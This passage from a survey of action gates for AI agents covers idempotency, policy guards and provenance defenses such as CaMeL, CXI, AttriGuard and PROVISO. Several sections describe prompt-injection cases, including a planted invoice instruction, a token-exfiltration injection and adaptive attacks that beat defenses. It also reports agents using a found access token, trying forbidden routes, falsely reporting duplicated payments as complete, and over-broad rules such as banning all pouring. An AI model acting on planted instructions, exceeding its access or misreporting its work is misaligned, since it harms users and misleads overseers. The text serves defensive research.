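A database can't include a bank transfer or an email in its transaction, so step 7 writes the command to an outbox, a table that the database updates in the same transaction as the verdict. A separate program, the relay, reads the outbox and sends each command to the outside service. If the relay crashes, its replacement finds the unsent commands in the table.

This leaves a gap between the verdict and the payment. In Salas's design, a policy change during that gap doesn't cancel the command, and cancelling it requires a new decision. The gap now lasts as long as the relay takes to send a command, usually much less time than the agent spends working.

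For the refund rule, the transaction must also deduct the $120 from the refundable amount when it writes the command. Otherwise B's refund could pass the check while A's is still waiting in the outbox. Salas describes reserving the effect's identity but not the money, so the designer has to add that step.

Salas tested a prototype for vendor onboarding. He also tested the central service, the relay and a stand-in for the outside service as separate programs on one computer. These tests used recorded proposals from Qwen3-14B, an open language model. In two of the three setups, he also sent eight commands directly to the outside service, as an agent with its own credentials could. Reconciliation means comparing the outside service's journal with the central records.

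| Setup | Commands in the outbox | Effects at the outside service | Direct bypasses | Bypasses detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All effects through the gate, with reconciliation | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct bypass, no reconciliation | 18 | 26 | 8 | 0 |
| Direct bypass, with reconciliation | 18 | 26 | 8 | 8 |

Without reconciliation, the central records were consistent and showed no sign of the eight extra effects. Reconciliation detected each bypass within about 130 milliseconds, but only after the effect had happened. It worked only because the outside journal was complete by construction. The tests support Salas's claim that the parts fit together, including after a relay restart. They don't measure throughput, performance over a wide network or the quality of the verifier, which Salas lists as open questions.

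Salas also tried a fallback for companies that can't send every effect through one central service. Three local gateways decided from cached information. In normal conditions they made 60 commits, none stale or duplicated. When he set a clock further off than the design allowed, a gateway that relied on time alone committed an effect about 26 milliseconds too early. When the coordinating servers lost their majority, the gateways stayed safe but took 545 milliseconds to recover, which missed the 500-millisecond target. Distributing the decision brings back timing problems that a single authority avoids.

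### When no answer comes back

Suppose the relay sends A's $120 refund to the payment service and the connection times out. A refusal would mean that no money had moved, but after a timeout the request may have failed, may have succeeded with the reply lost, or may still be on its way. Sending it again could pay the customer twice, and giving up could leave the customer without the money.

*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) defines three possible outcomes for a commit attempt. "Commit" requires a matching receipt from the service that made the change. "Deny" means the gate stopped the action before it had any effect. "Indeterminate" means the effect may have occurred but no valid receipt is available. After an indeterminate outcome, the caller must look up the original operation before doing anything else.

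Even if the agent looks up the refund, it may not be able to tell whether to resend the request. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves this by comparing a request that has been lost with one that is still in transit and will take effect later. Until the delayed request takes effect, every query shows no refund in both cases. An agent that is sure to complete the task in the first case must eventually resend the request. If the original is delayed long enough, the agent will also resend it in the second case, and the customer will receive two payments. If the service guarantees a maximum delay, the agent can wait that long and then check.

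Li measured the problem with 25,930 runs on six simulated services. Six leading models were told to act exactly once. They duplicated the effect in 0.5% of runs when it had already occurred and only the reply was missing, but in 56% when the original request was still in transit. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete.

Waiting worked when the delay was short and fixed. With a 90-second delay, an enforced two-minute wait led to exactly one effect in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait succeeded in only 84% of runs.

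### Giving each effect an identity

The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the caller sends with a request and repeats on every retry. The service carries out the request for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. The relay can then send A's refund again without knowing what happened to the first attempt. If the original request arrives late, the service recognizes the key and does not issue a second refund.

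When Li's services accepted keys on every write, the share of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. All the remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key at first or changed it on the retry. When a program attached the keys automatically, the share of runs with exactly the required effects rose to 99%.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives another reason not to let the model choose the key. When GPT-5.6 Luna was offered a valid key and an extra one, it reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions if the extra one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 if the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

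How a program builds the key also matters. Zhu and Wang compute it from the identifiers of the task and the request, so it stays the same if the agent switches from a web page to a command line. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) instead proposes a hash of the agent's identity, the action's type and contents, and a time interval. If a program recomputes this key after the interval ends, the retry gets a new key and may repeat the payment. If the same agent issues two legitimate $20 refunds with identical contents within one interval, the service would treat the second as a repeat and not pay it.

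A key also can't replace the balance check. If A and B are answering separate claims, their refunds have different keys, so the service would pay both. *From Evidence to Effect* (2026) combines the two protections. One transaction checks the approval, uses it up, and reserves a key for the effect. The receiving service then checks the authority again and applies at most one effect per key.

Zhu and Wang tested their protocol with 168 deliberate faults in a simulated system. The gate stopped 132 of them before any effect occurred. Another 24 were attempts to repeat a completed operation, and none produced a second effect. In the last 12, the effect occurred but the receipt went missing, and the system reported "indeterminate". Every result matched the specification, but Zhu and Wang wrote both the faults and the specification, and they have kept the code and records private.

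### Acting without knowing the state

Some services accept no keys, and others forget them after a time. The gate may then have to decide without knowing which state the system is in. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, handle this by keeping a set B of all states that fit the evidence. In the notation used earlier, and provided that nothing has gone wrong yet, their check amounts to

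a is admissible given B if and only if Adm(s, a) = true for every s in B.

If a refund request without a key times out, B includes a state in which the first refund is still on its way, so a second refund is inadmissible, however unlikely that state is. With a valid key, the retry is safe in every state in B and the gate can allow it. Once the key expires, the gate must block the retry again unless other evidence has ruled out the dangerous states. While the retry is blocked, the agent can still query the service, wait, continue with other parts of the task or hand the case to a person.

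Zhu and colleagues compared ways of choosing among these options in 37 simulated situations. Stopping immediately led to a confirmed safe completion in two. A planner that searched several steps ahead achieved 28, as did three simpler strategies, including fixed rules. The planner took a total of 9.5 seconds of computing time to make its choices, compared with 0.14 seconds for one set of rules, and saved four units out of 192 in simulated fees. When two small language models chose the actions, the planner's advice raised confirmed completions from 9 to 30 out of 58. The experiment didn't test whether advice from the simple rules would have helped as much.

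All these results depend on a complete list, supplied by the researchers, of the ways each service might behave. A real payment provider may behave in a way that isn't on the list, and the gate could then wrongly classify a retry as safe. Even with the full list, each of the four active strategies left nine of the 37 situations unresolved and handed six of those to a person.

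## Benchmark experiments: checks written as fixed rules and code

An ordinary program can test many facts about a proposed action without consulting a language model. For the refund agent, five common kinds of check look like this:

| Check | Refund example | Where the program finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The amount is a positive number | The proposal |
| Existence of the target | The order number exists | The order records |
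| Argument range | The amount is at most $500 | The proposal |
| Required earlier step | The customer has confirmed the refund | The conversation and the log of earlier calls |
| Facts in records | $180 is still refundable, and the customer has returned the item | The order records |

Anyone can read the code of such a check to find out why it blocked an action. These checks are weaker at handling free text. A program can look up a balance exactly, but customers confirm a refund in many ways ("yes", "go ahead", "fine by me"). *PolicyGuard* (2026) criticizes an earlier system whose airline rules search messages for listed keywords, because a paraphrase can defeat them. A rule can also test where an argument came from, such as whether the customer or a web page supplied a bank account number.

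### Success, clean failure and silent failure

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested simple checks on shell commands and code edits. The study sorts the outcomes into three classes:

- **Success:** the action has the intended effect.
- **Clean failure:** the gate refuses the action or the action doesn't take effect, and the agent finds out.
- **Silent failure:** the action has a wrong effect, and nothing raises an error.

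An agent can try again after a clean failure, but after a silent failure it carries on as if the step had worked. A system that rolls back changes when it detects an error won't undo the change, and a test suite will miss the damage if no test covers that part of the code.

To count silent failures, Althoubi defines the correct effect before anything runs. For a code edit, Althoubi creates the finished file first and derives the edit instruction from it, so nobody has to decide afterwards what the edit was supposed to do. A program then applies the instruction after the surrounding lines have shifted or their indentation has changed, and compares the result with the correct one.

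### Shell commands

The command benchmark has 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Of these, 1,986 are valid commands from tldr, a community collection of examples. Althoubi made the other 7,944 by introducing four kinds of error in equal numbers: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an invalid long option or an invalid short option.

The gate checks a command by having the shell parse it without running it, looking up whether the program is installed, and comparing each option with those in the program's help text.

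| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Syntax and program | 50.0% | 0% |
| Syntax, program and options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, but abstaining on ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

All 198 false blocks came from the option check. In each case the tool accepted the option, but Althoubi's program had failed to extract it from the help text.

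The gate abstains when the evidence is too weak to judge an option, and lets the command through. It does this for options with one dash and several letters, such as "-rn", which may be one option or two written together. This removes almost a third of the false blocks. The gate still catches every invalid command it caught before, but none of the invalid commands in the benchmark contained an error of this form, so the benchmark couldn't have shown a loss.

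The gate can also let only the syntax and program checks block a command, while the option check just issues a warning. This setup still stops half of the errors and blocks no valid commands, but it attaches an unnecessary warning to 7.0% of valid commands.

Four-fifths of the benchmark's commands are invalid. If only 50 in 1,000 were invalid, as in the earlier hypothetical example, the full gate would block about 48 of them along with about 95 valid commands, so about two out of three blocks would be mistakes.

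The benchmark's design also contributed a lot to the perfect scores for syntax and programs. The gate uses the same shell parser and program lookup as the tests that confirmed the errors, although Althoubi describes those tests as independent of the gate. The valid commands include only those whose programs were installed. These results confirm that the two checks work as intended, but don't show what share of an agent's real mistakes the checks would catch.

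When a single command calls a missing program, the gate adds little, since the shell would report the error anyway. It helps more when several commands run in sequence, because the shell may execute the first few before it reaches the faulty one.

### Code edits and the form of an action

The second benchmark has 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi wrote each edit in several formats, which differ in how they identify the code to change. The table shows the results when the file's layout changed after the agent read it.

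| How the edit identifies its place | Applied correctly | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact text to replace | 17.6% | 0% |
| Text to replace, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Text to replace, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff (the change with surrounding lines) | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |

Line-number edits corrupted almost every file when the text had shifted by one line. An instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 gives the program nothing to compare with the file, so it overwrites whatever is there. If the instruction instead quotes the old text and that text has changed, the program can't find it and reports a failure.

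Function names can be as unreliable as line numbers. Edits that replaced a whole function by name hit the wrong function in 12.7% of cases even when the file hadn't changed, because some files had two functions with the same name. Quoted text may also occur twice in a file. When Althoubi let the program use the first match instead of refusing the edit, exact replacement of quoted text failed silently in 2.0% of cases.

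Althoubi's own method, Robust-Apply, accepts an approximate match only if it is at least 90% similar to the quoted text and clearly better than the next candidate. Otherwise, it refuses the edit. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching. Refusing more edits is worthwhile if nobody will test the code afterwards. Robust-Apply is also safer for edits that change several places at once, where ordinary approximate matching failed silently 39% of the time.

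A designer therefore has to decide what happens when a check abstains. The gate can often let through a command with a doubtful option, because the tool itself will usually reject a bad one. The gate should refuse an edit whose location is doubtful, because there is no similar later check on the location.

The same principle could help with refunds. If a proposal contains only an order number and an amount, a wrong order number looks valid if it matches another customer's order. If the proposal must also give the customer's name and the balance the agent expects, the gate can check both against the order. Althoubi suggests extending the method to database writes and calls to other software services, but tested neither.

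The checks don't check intent, so they pass a correctly written command that deletes the wrong folder, or an edit that puts faulty code in the right place. Althoubi also assumes that nobody is trying to get around the gate. The errors in both benchmarks are artificial, and the study's only real model output was 42 commands and 9 edits, all valid. The study therefore doesn't estimate how many real errors the gate would miss.

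### The refund rule in a rule language

A company's rules concern more than whether a command is valid. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (one or more conditions, called predicates) and an enforcement (what happens if all the conditions are true). The refund rule could look like this:

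```
rule @refund_over_balance
trigger
  IssueRefund
check
  exceeds_refundable_balance
enforce
  stop
end
```

A developer writes the predicate as a separate function that looks up the order and compares the refund with the remaining balance. When the agent proposes the $250 refund, the trigger activates the rule just before the refund runs. The predicate is true, so AgentSpec stops the agent, which ends its whole task. With a different rule, AgentSpec could instead ask a person to decide, run a prepared action, or return the violation to the model so that it can plan another step.

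Two features of the AgentSpec language make mistakes easy. A rule takes effect only when all its predicates are true. If the shop added "no recorded return" to this rule, AgentSpec would stop only refunds that both exceed the balance and lack a return. To stop refunds with either problem, the shop needs two rules. AgentSpec also allows any action that no rule covers. If the agent has a second tool, "StoreCredit", the refund rule doesn't apply to it.

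Wang and colleagues tested 25 handwritten rules on RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of 750 risky coding instructions. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The paper's summary gives a figure of over 90%, which fits the counts if one leaves out two categories in which, on inspection, the agent's programs didn't contain the requested flaw. Among the other categories, the rules flagged all 30 programs with predictable cryptography but only 3 of 25 with side-channel weaknesses, which leak secrets through signs such as timing.

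The researchers then inspected the flagged programs, found 17% of them harmless, and allowed those to run. They report no trial on ordinary coding tasks, so the false-block rate in normal work is unknown. In their tests with a household robot, the rules eliminated hazardous actions in all ten categories of danger, but the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating the predicates took less than three milliseconds on average.

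Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios, whereas handwritten rules prevented them in all eight. Some of o1's rules were much too broad. When given a vague instruction to prevent unsafe pouring, it banned all pouring, including watering plants.

### Company policies compiled into code

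Most companies already have written policies, and translating them by hand takes time. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, use language models to do most of the work before the agent starts:

1. A model finds the policy statements that apply to each tool.
2. It writes examples of requests that obey or violate each statement.
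3. A model turns the examples into tests and writes code for a guard, which is a small gate for one tool.
4. It revises the code until the guard passes the tests or the attempts run out.

An expert can correct the extracted statements and the code. When the agent later proposes an action, the guard reads the call's arguments, the conversation and, through read-only tools, the company's records. If it finds a violation, it blocks the call and tells the agent which policy the call would break.

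Zwerdling and colleagues tested the guards on the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. One of its policies allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking but requires insurance for later cancellations of economy tickets. The researchers used the 22 of 50 tasks in which the customer asks for something the policies forbid.

| | Successful attempts | Tasks solved in all ten attempts |
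|---|---|---|
| Policy in the agent's instructions | 45.0% | 22.7% |
| Automatically generated guards | 68.5% | 50.0% |

Reminding the agent of the policy before each action did much less, raising the share of tasks solved in all ten attempts to 27.3%.

The automatically generated guards passed an average of 75% of the 61 tests that the researchers wrote by hand, and 82% when generation started from a correct list of policy statements. They failed more often on acceptable requests than on forbidden ones, partly because faulty code kept them from finishing. This suggests that the guards would wrongly block some acceptable requests, but the main experiment left out the 28 tasks in which such blocks would have done the most harm.

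*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses a larger set of tasks, with all 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from a later version of the benchmark. Its rules are written in Datalog, a logic language for querying facts. In runs where the gate refused at least one action, compliance improved without a substantial drop in task success.

If researchers count violations against the gate's own rules, a working gate will score perfectly even if those rules misstate the policy. *NOMOS* (2026) instead checks the recorded actions against a separate set of handwritten rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop. Translating a policy into rules can also make it stricter. *LEANGUARD* (2026) turned the policies for three businesses into 45 rules, which its researchers reviewed by hand. Two were stricter than the written policies, so the researchers separately counted the calls that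 those two stopped.

Even a correct guard checks only the actions that the agent proposes. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect when the agent fails to attempt a cancellation that the policy requires. *PolicyGuide* (2026) addresses this with a program that tracks the required steps and prompts the agent to complete them. The paper reports an average gain of 20 percentage points on a measure that requires success in repeated attempts.

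Guards can also approve every step of a process that, taken as a whole, breaks the policy. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes four types of this failure, one of which involves running totals. For example, if refunds above $500 need a manager's approval, an agent could pay a customer $900 in two refunds of $450. A rule that adds up the refunds would catch this, but someone has to think of writing it. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that executable rules don't prove that a policy is complete, and recommends testing them with scenarios written by people who didn't write the rules.

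Developers can already use these generated guards through a component of Langflow's agent-building software, which runs the system from Zwerdling and colleagues. Its documentation, *Policies (Beta)*, includes no evidence of how well the component works.

### A rules file and a gate

Many programmers instead rely on a simple text file of rules that a coding agent reads before it starts work. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) set out to compare such a file with an enforced gate, using four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Dhuri deposited the hypotheses and analysis code in an online archive before the runs and turned off the agents' own permission prompts.

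Three of the agents faced situations that could lead them to send a forbidden request to a simulated service. In one, the service rejected the normal request, but a forbidden older route was still available. In another, the agent could use a destructive administrator command as a shortcut. The third contained a prompt injection that told the agent to send its access token elsewhere. The gate was a program with a fixed list of forbidden requests. Some runs had the rules file, some had a file of similar length without any relevant rules, and some had no file.

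| File | Gate | Runs | Runs with a forbidden request | Runs in which it reached the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| Rules file | Yes | 45 | 2 | 0 |
| Neutral file | No | 45 | 7 | 7 |

With the gate in place, only OpenCode made any attempts. It sent 11 requests, and the gate blocked them all. Without the gate, the service itself refused the requests in three of the seven runs.

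These counts can't show whether the rules file works. That requires comparing runs with the rules file to runs without any file, all with the gate off. Dhuri planned such runs, but a script error left the gate on. Each situation also had only 15 runs per type of file, partly because Gemini CLI's prepaid credit ran out, and Dhuri had set a minimum of 20 for a verdict. Dhuri therefore reaches no verdict on any of these hypotheses or on a fourth situation, in which a file recommended an invented software package and there was no gate.

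The gate's perfect record is also weak evidence, because Dhuri knew the forbidden requests in advance and put them on its list. A company's gate would miss any dangerous request that nobody had listed.

One result suggests the file may have some influence. OpenCode found an access token and used it in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. With the rules file, the token never reached the service, although the gate blocked one attempt to use it. Five runs per condition are too few to confirm this influence.

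The rules file had a clearer effect on ordinary programming tasks. One rule required an idempotency key for any operation a caller might retry, and another required the agent to implement exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI wrote code that required a key even where the task hadn't mentioned one. Dhuri's hidden tests sent no keys, so many of them failed. Codex CLI passed an average of 67.7% of the tests, compared with 99.0% without a rules file. Every other agent's average changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Dhuri accepts that Codex CLI's reading of the rules was defensible.

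Compiling the rules file into code would make every agent follow the same interpretation, but somebody would still have to choose the right one. Dhuri cites ContextCov, a system by Sharma that compiles rules files this way. Compliance was 88.3% with ContextCov, compared with 67.0% when the agent only had the same rules in its instructions.

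## Benchmark experiments: checks on where an action's authority came from

Fixed rules can check that a payment names a real account and stays under a limit. They usually can't show whether the user wanted the payment or the agent got the idea from something it read. Suppose a company's agent can read files and make payments of up to $5,000. A plumber's invoice contains an account number, an amount of $1,200 and the line "Overdue: pay today."

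| User's request | What the agent takes from the invoice | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay the plumber's invoice" | The account number and the amount | Pay $1,200 to that account |
| "Summarize this month's invoices" | The account number, the amount and the decision to pay | Pay $1,200 to that account |

The two proposed actions are identical and both pass a permission check, but the user authorized only the first. To tell them apart, a gate needs the provenance of the decision to pay as well as that of the values.

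Even in the first case, the invoice is a weak source for the account number, because anyone who can alter the file can insert their own. A well-designed gate would take the number from the invoice but check it against the company's supplier records before the payment runs.

### CaMeL: plan first, read later

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how it works. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. For the request to pay, the program might be:

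```
invoice = read_file("plumber.pdf")
account = extract(invoice, "account number")
amount  = extract(invoice, "amount due")
pay(account, amount)
```

An interpreter runs this program. For the two "extract" lines, it calls a second, quarantined model, which reads the invoice but has no tools. The planner wrote the "pay" line before anything opened the file. If the user had asked only for a summary, the program would have no "pay" line, and nothing in the invoice could add one.

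The invoice could still supply a false account number. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and who may read it, and a policy can check these tags before a tool runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models such tags mathematically and proves that changes to untrusted text can't affect any value tagged as trusted.

Someone must still decide which arguments need a trusted source. In the LLMbda example, an email's subject and body must be trusted, while the recipient's address may come from an untrusted message. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) gives the opposite example, in which a web page may determine an email's body but not its recipient.

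The tags must also record which data determined a choice between values. Suppose the user supplies two account numbers, and the program uses one if the invoice contains the word "urgent" and the other if it doesn't. Both numbers came from the user, but the invoice determined which one was used. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that tags that ignore such choices don't protect every plan. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to cover them, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, acknowledges that the interpreter can miss some of these dependencies, particularly on branches that the program doesn't take.

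### Context-to-Execution Integrity: authority for each part of an action

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, puts the decisive check later, just before the action runs. The gate, CXI for short, takes six steps:

1. It converts the proposal into an action manifest, a standard record of the action that includes the policy version, the state of the target system and a single-use number.
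2. It checks the authority behind each protected field, meaning each field that selects, authorizes or shapes the effect.
3. If the target system will interpret some content, such as a code patch, the gate compares it with an exact-effect commitment, which specifies the change that trusted code has authorized.
4. It looks for a capability, a permit for this action to happen.
5. It uses up the capability in a ledger and receives a lease for one execution.
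6. It runs the action under that lease.

Writing m for the manifest, the guarantee is

Admit(m) ⇒ Fields(m) ∧ Effects(m) ∧ Invoke(m)

The gate admits an action only if its fields, its effects and its execution all have authority for the same manifest, so evidence for one payment can't be used to support another.

For the plumber's invoice, a policy could assign authority like this:

| Field | Acceptable source |
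|---|---|
| Operation ("pay") | The user's request |
| Account number | The invoice, after trusted code has matched the number to the supplier records |
| Amount | The invoice, after trusted code has matched it to the purchase order |
| Approval | The company's approval records, never the word "approved" in the invoice |
| Payment note | Text from the invoice, if no program will act on it |

When the account number passes its test, trusted code issues a "typed release" that is valid only for that field, not for the amount or the choice of tool.

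CXI also takes into account what influenced a field. If the invoice led the agent to choose "pay", CXI treats the choice as coming from the invoice, even though the word appears in the company's own list of tools. CXI also marks a summary of the invoice as coming from the invoice.

Nobody can read such influences directly from a model's output, so CXI controls what the model sees. With open models, it generates each protected field separately, from a prompt containing only trusted information and releases valid for that field. With commercial models, one component reads the outside text and extracts facts, and another fills in the protected fields without seeing that text. This resembles CaMeL's separation, applied field by field. Santos-Grueiro notes that outsiders can't verify what happens inside a commercial provider's system.

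A trusted source isn't enough either. If the agent takes an account number from the supplier records but picks the wrong supplier, a simple provenance check accepts it. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) addresses these trusted but unauthorized values by also comparing each important argument with what the user asked for. CXI similarly requires authority for the particular value.

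Exact-effect commitments matter most for code. A bug report has to influence the patch that fixes the bug, so the gate can't require a patch to be free of outside influence. Instead, CXI works out which files the patch would change and their old and new contents, and trusted code checks that change. If someone edits the patch afterwards or applies it to another version of the code, its digital fingerprint no longer matches and the gate blocks it. The commitment doesn't show that the authorized change is good.

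The capability covers the decision to act. It works only once, like an approval in Gu and Zhu's Petri net, so if a line in the invoice prompts the agent to pay a second time, the gate blocks the payment.

#### What the CXI experiments found

Santos-Grueiro ran coding agents through 400 tasks:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Completed safely | 231 |
| The system couldn't parse the model's output | 73 |
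| The proposed effect had no authorization | 61 |
| The action ran but the task failed | 35 |

The agents completed 58% of the tasks, and no unauthorized field, effect or execution got through. CXI also ran on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel and banking tasks while some of the material they read contains planted instructions. Of the 720 runs, 199 (28%) were safe completions, but that rate combines six defense conditions and isn't CXI's own. In the conditions that used exact-effect checks, the gate admitted 204 actions, none of them unauthorized.

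As in Santos-Grueiro's test of withdrawn approvals, the scoring applied the same rule as the gate, so these zeros can't show that the policy is right.

Comparisons with weaker checks are more informative. In 192 constructed cases, a check of the action's format alone let every unauthorized value through, while CXI blocked them all and still allowed the harmless actions. In a separate set of 20 attacks, a check on the source of each argument stopped 12, and the full system stopped all 20. The source check was Santos-Grueiro's approximation of earlier designs, not one of the published systems.

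Writing the policy takes the most effort. The study's 24 kinds of action had 149 fields, 85 of them protected, and the code that checks them had 141 tests. An audit found 18 problems in the policies, including missing limits on releases and approvals in ordinary prose. Running time depends on the model. Preparing the restrictions for an open model took about 0.16 milliseconds per case, but requests to commercial models on the AgentDojo cases took 9 to 15 seconds because they needed separate reading and writing steps.

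### AttriGuard: would the agent still propose the action?

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a proposed action by rerunning the agent's latest step. Before the rerun, a language model rewrites the outside text to weaken any instructions in it, while the user's request and the agent's earlier actions stay the same. The model turns structured data into prose and direct address into reported speech, so "pay today" might become "the text states that payment is due today."

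If the user asked the agent to pay the invoice, it should still propose the payment. If the user asked for a summary, the payment should disappear. He and colleagues express this as the control effect of the outside text on a proposed call c:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the original text, and p₀(c) is the probability if that text could supply facts but not steer the agent. If the user wanted a summary and the probability of paying falls from 0.80 to 0.01, the control effect is log(0.80/0.01), or about 4.4. If the user wanted to pay and the probability falls only from 0.95 to 0.90, the effect is about 0.05.

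Commercial models don't provide these probabilities for whole actions, so AttriGuard checks whether the call reappears in the rerun. It allows the call if the rerun repeats it with the same arguments and blocks it if the rerun doesn't call that tool. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, a judge model decides. The action that runs uses the original text, because rewriting can lose details. When the agent worked from the rewritten text alone, it completed 62% of harmless tasks, compared with 71% under the normal design.

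He and colleagues compared AttriGuard with CaMeL on AgentDojo, using four fixed types of attack and up to 882 cases of each. The table averages the attack results over all four types, but its times come from only one type.

| Model and defense | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no defense | 16.9% | 57.6% | 42.7% | 11 s |
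| Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL | 0% | 38.0% | 42.5% | 165 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AttriGuard | 0% | 67.4% | 52.3% | 32 s |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defense | 15.5% | 59.8% | 47.7% | 14 s |
| Llama 3.3 70B, CaMeL | 0% | 37.0% | 39.3% | 105 s |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard | 0% | 54.3% | 48.0% | 41 s |

AttriGuard's ten-point gain on harmless tasks with Gemini is odd, since a gate that only blocks actions shouldn't make an agent more capable. AttriGuard also tells the agent to make independent calls together. That instruction and chance variation between runs may both have contributed to the gain. With Llama, AttriGuard roughly doubled the agent's input tokens (word fragments) compared with no defense, not counting those used by the models that rewrite text and judge arguments.

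Because fixed attacks are a lenient test, He and colleagues gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defense and up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases, with AttriGuard at its strongest setting. The attacker succeeded in 4 cases with Gemini (6.6%) and 6 with Llama (9.8%). MELON, another defense based on rerunning the agent, had stopped every fixed attack on these cases with Gemini, but the automated attacker succeeded in 82% of the cases. Every successful attack on AttriGuard got the agent to visit a website that seemed relevant to its task. Such a visit can look like something the user would want, so it can pass the rerun check.

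### PROVISO: compared with what?

Blocking a payment is also harmful if the plumber was supposed to get the money. In *PROVISO*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore train a small neural network to compare the proposed action with an alternative just before the agent commits the action. The alternative can be a refusal or another way of doing the task. The network receives text labeled as trusted, external, proposed or alternative, and estimates how safe and useful each option would be.

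When the alternative to allowing an action is refusing it, allowing a harmless action or refusing an unsafe one scores 1. If p is the estimated probability that the action is unsafe, the expected score is 1 − p for allowing it and p for refusing it, so refusal is better when p exceeds one half. Yan and colleagues then adjust this threshold on separate data. For individual tool calls, their gate blocks any call with an estimated risk of at least 0.5%.

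On 707 calls from the ToolSafe benchmark, PROVISO missed 1 of 340 unsafe calls (0.3%) and blocked 5 of 367 harmless ones (1.4%). TS-Guard, a model released with the benchmark, missed 33 unsafe calls and blocked 20 harmless ones. PROVISO had trained on 5,769 other calls from ToolSafe, and Yan and colleagues didn't test whether a trained network works in a different setting.

The AgentDojo experiment compared whole runs rather than single actions. An agent using Gemma 4 31B completed each task twice in a copy of the environment, with a different defense each time. PROVISO then chose which run to carry out.

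| Choice | Task completed and attack failed, out of 2,516 attacked tasks |
|---|---|
| Always the default run | 2,066 (82.1%) |
| Always the recovery run | 2,034 (80.8%) |
| The run PROVISO chose | 2,147 (85.3%) |

Seven attacks succeeded (0.28%). Counting all completed tasks, PROVISO reached 85.4% under attack and 87.6% without attacks. PROVISO's choice added only 3.2 percentage points over always taking the default run, so most of the protection came from the defenses in the two runs. These figures aren't comparable with AttriGuard's because the agents, attacks and task selection differ.

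There is little evidence that the provenance labels themselves help. On AgentDojo, the network received outside text as part of each run, without a separate label. In a test on malicious add-ons for agents, removing the labels lowered F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) from 85.8 to 85.3, which is within the margin of error.

A simulated payment test is closer to the example of the plumber's invoice. The user authorized an invoice, and in a quarter of the cases other files conflicted with that authorization. PROVISO scored 88.5% on successful payments, with unsafe transfers below 0.4%. When the researchers stopped the network from reading its stored evidence a second time, the score fell to 78.5%, and the drop was larger where the sources disagreed.

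The network itself takes little compute, but the comparison requires executing two complete runs. It also requires an environment that can be restored afterwards, unlike a live bank account. Training needs labeled outcomes from each setting. Yan and colleagues tested no attacks designed specifically against PROVISO.

### When the next step depends on the text

A gate that ignored everything the agent read would be safe from planted instructions but of little use. Users give outside text different amounts of control:

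| Request | What the text decides |
|---|---|
| Pay the plumber's invoice | The account number and the amount |
| Email Alice if this page is in English, otherwise Bob | Which of two permitted actions to take |
| Complete the to-do list in this file | The actions themselves |

CaMeL can handle the email request if its planner writes both options into the program, but it can't handle the to-do list because the planner would have to read untrusted text to know the steps. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies this as a limit of all designs that separate the two models this way. He et al. attribute CaMeL's low completion rates in their tests to planning without outside data, though they didn't isolate that cause.

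CXI can turn a fact in the text into permission to act if someone has written a rule for it. For example, a company could authorize the agent to pay any invoice that matches an open purchase order and a delivery record. The authority then comes from the company's rule, while the invoice only supplies facts. CXI made no false blocks in 100 test workflows with 270 steps, but the policy already covered those workflows. An unexpected item on a to-do list would fail the check. In the coding tests, 61 tasks ended because the effect was not authorized, but that total doesn't show how many of the refused changes a programmer would have accepted.

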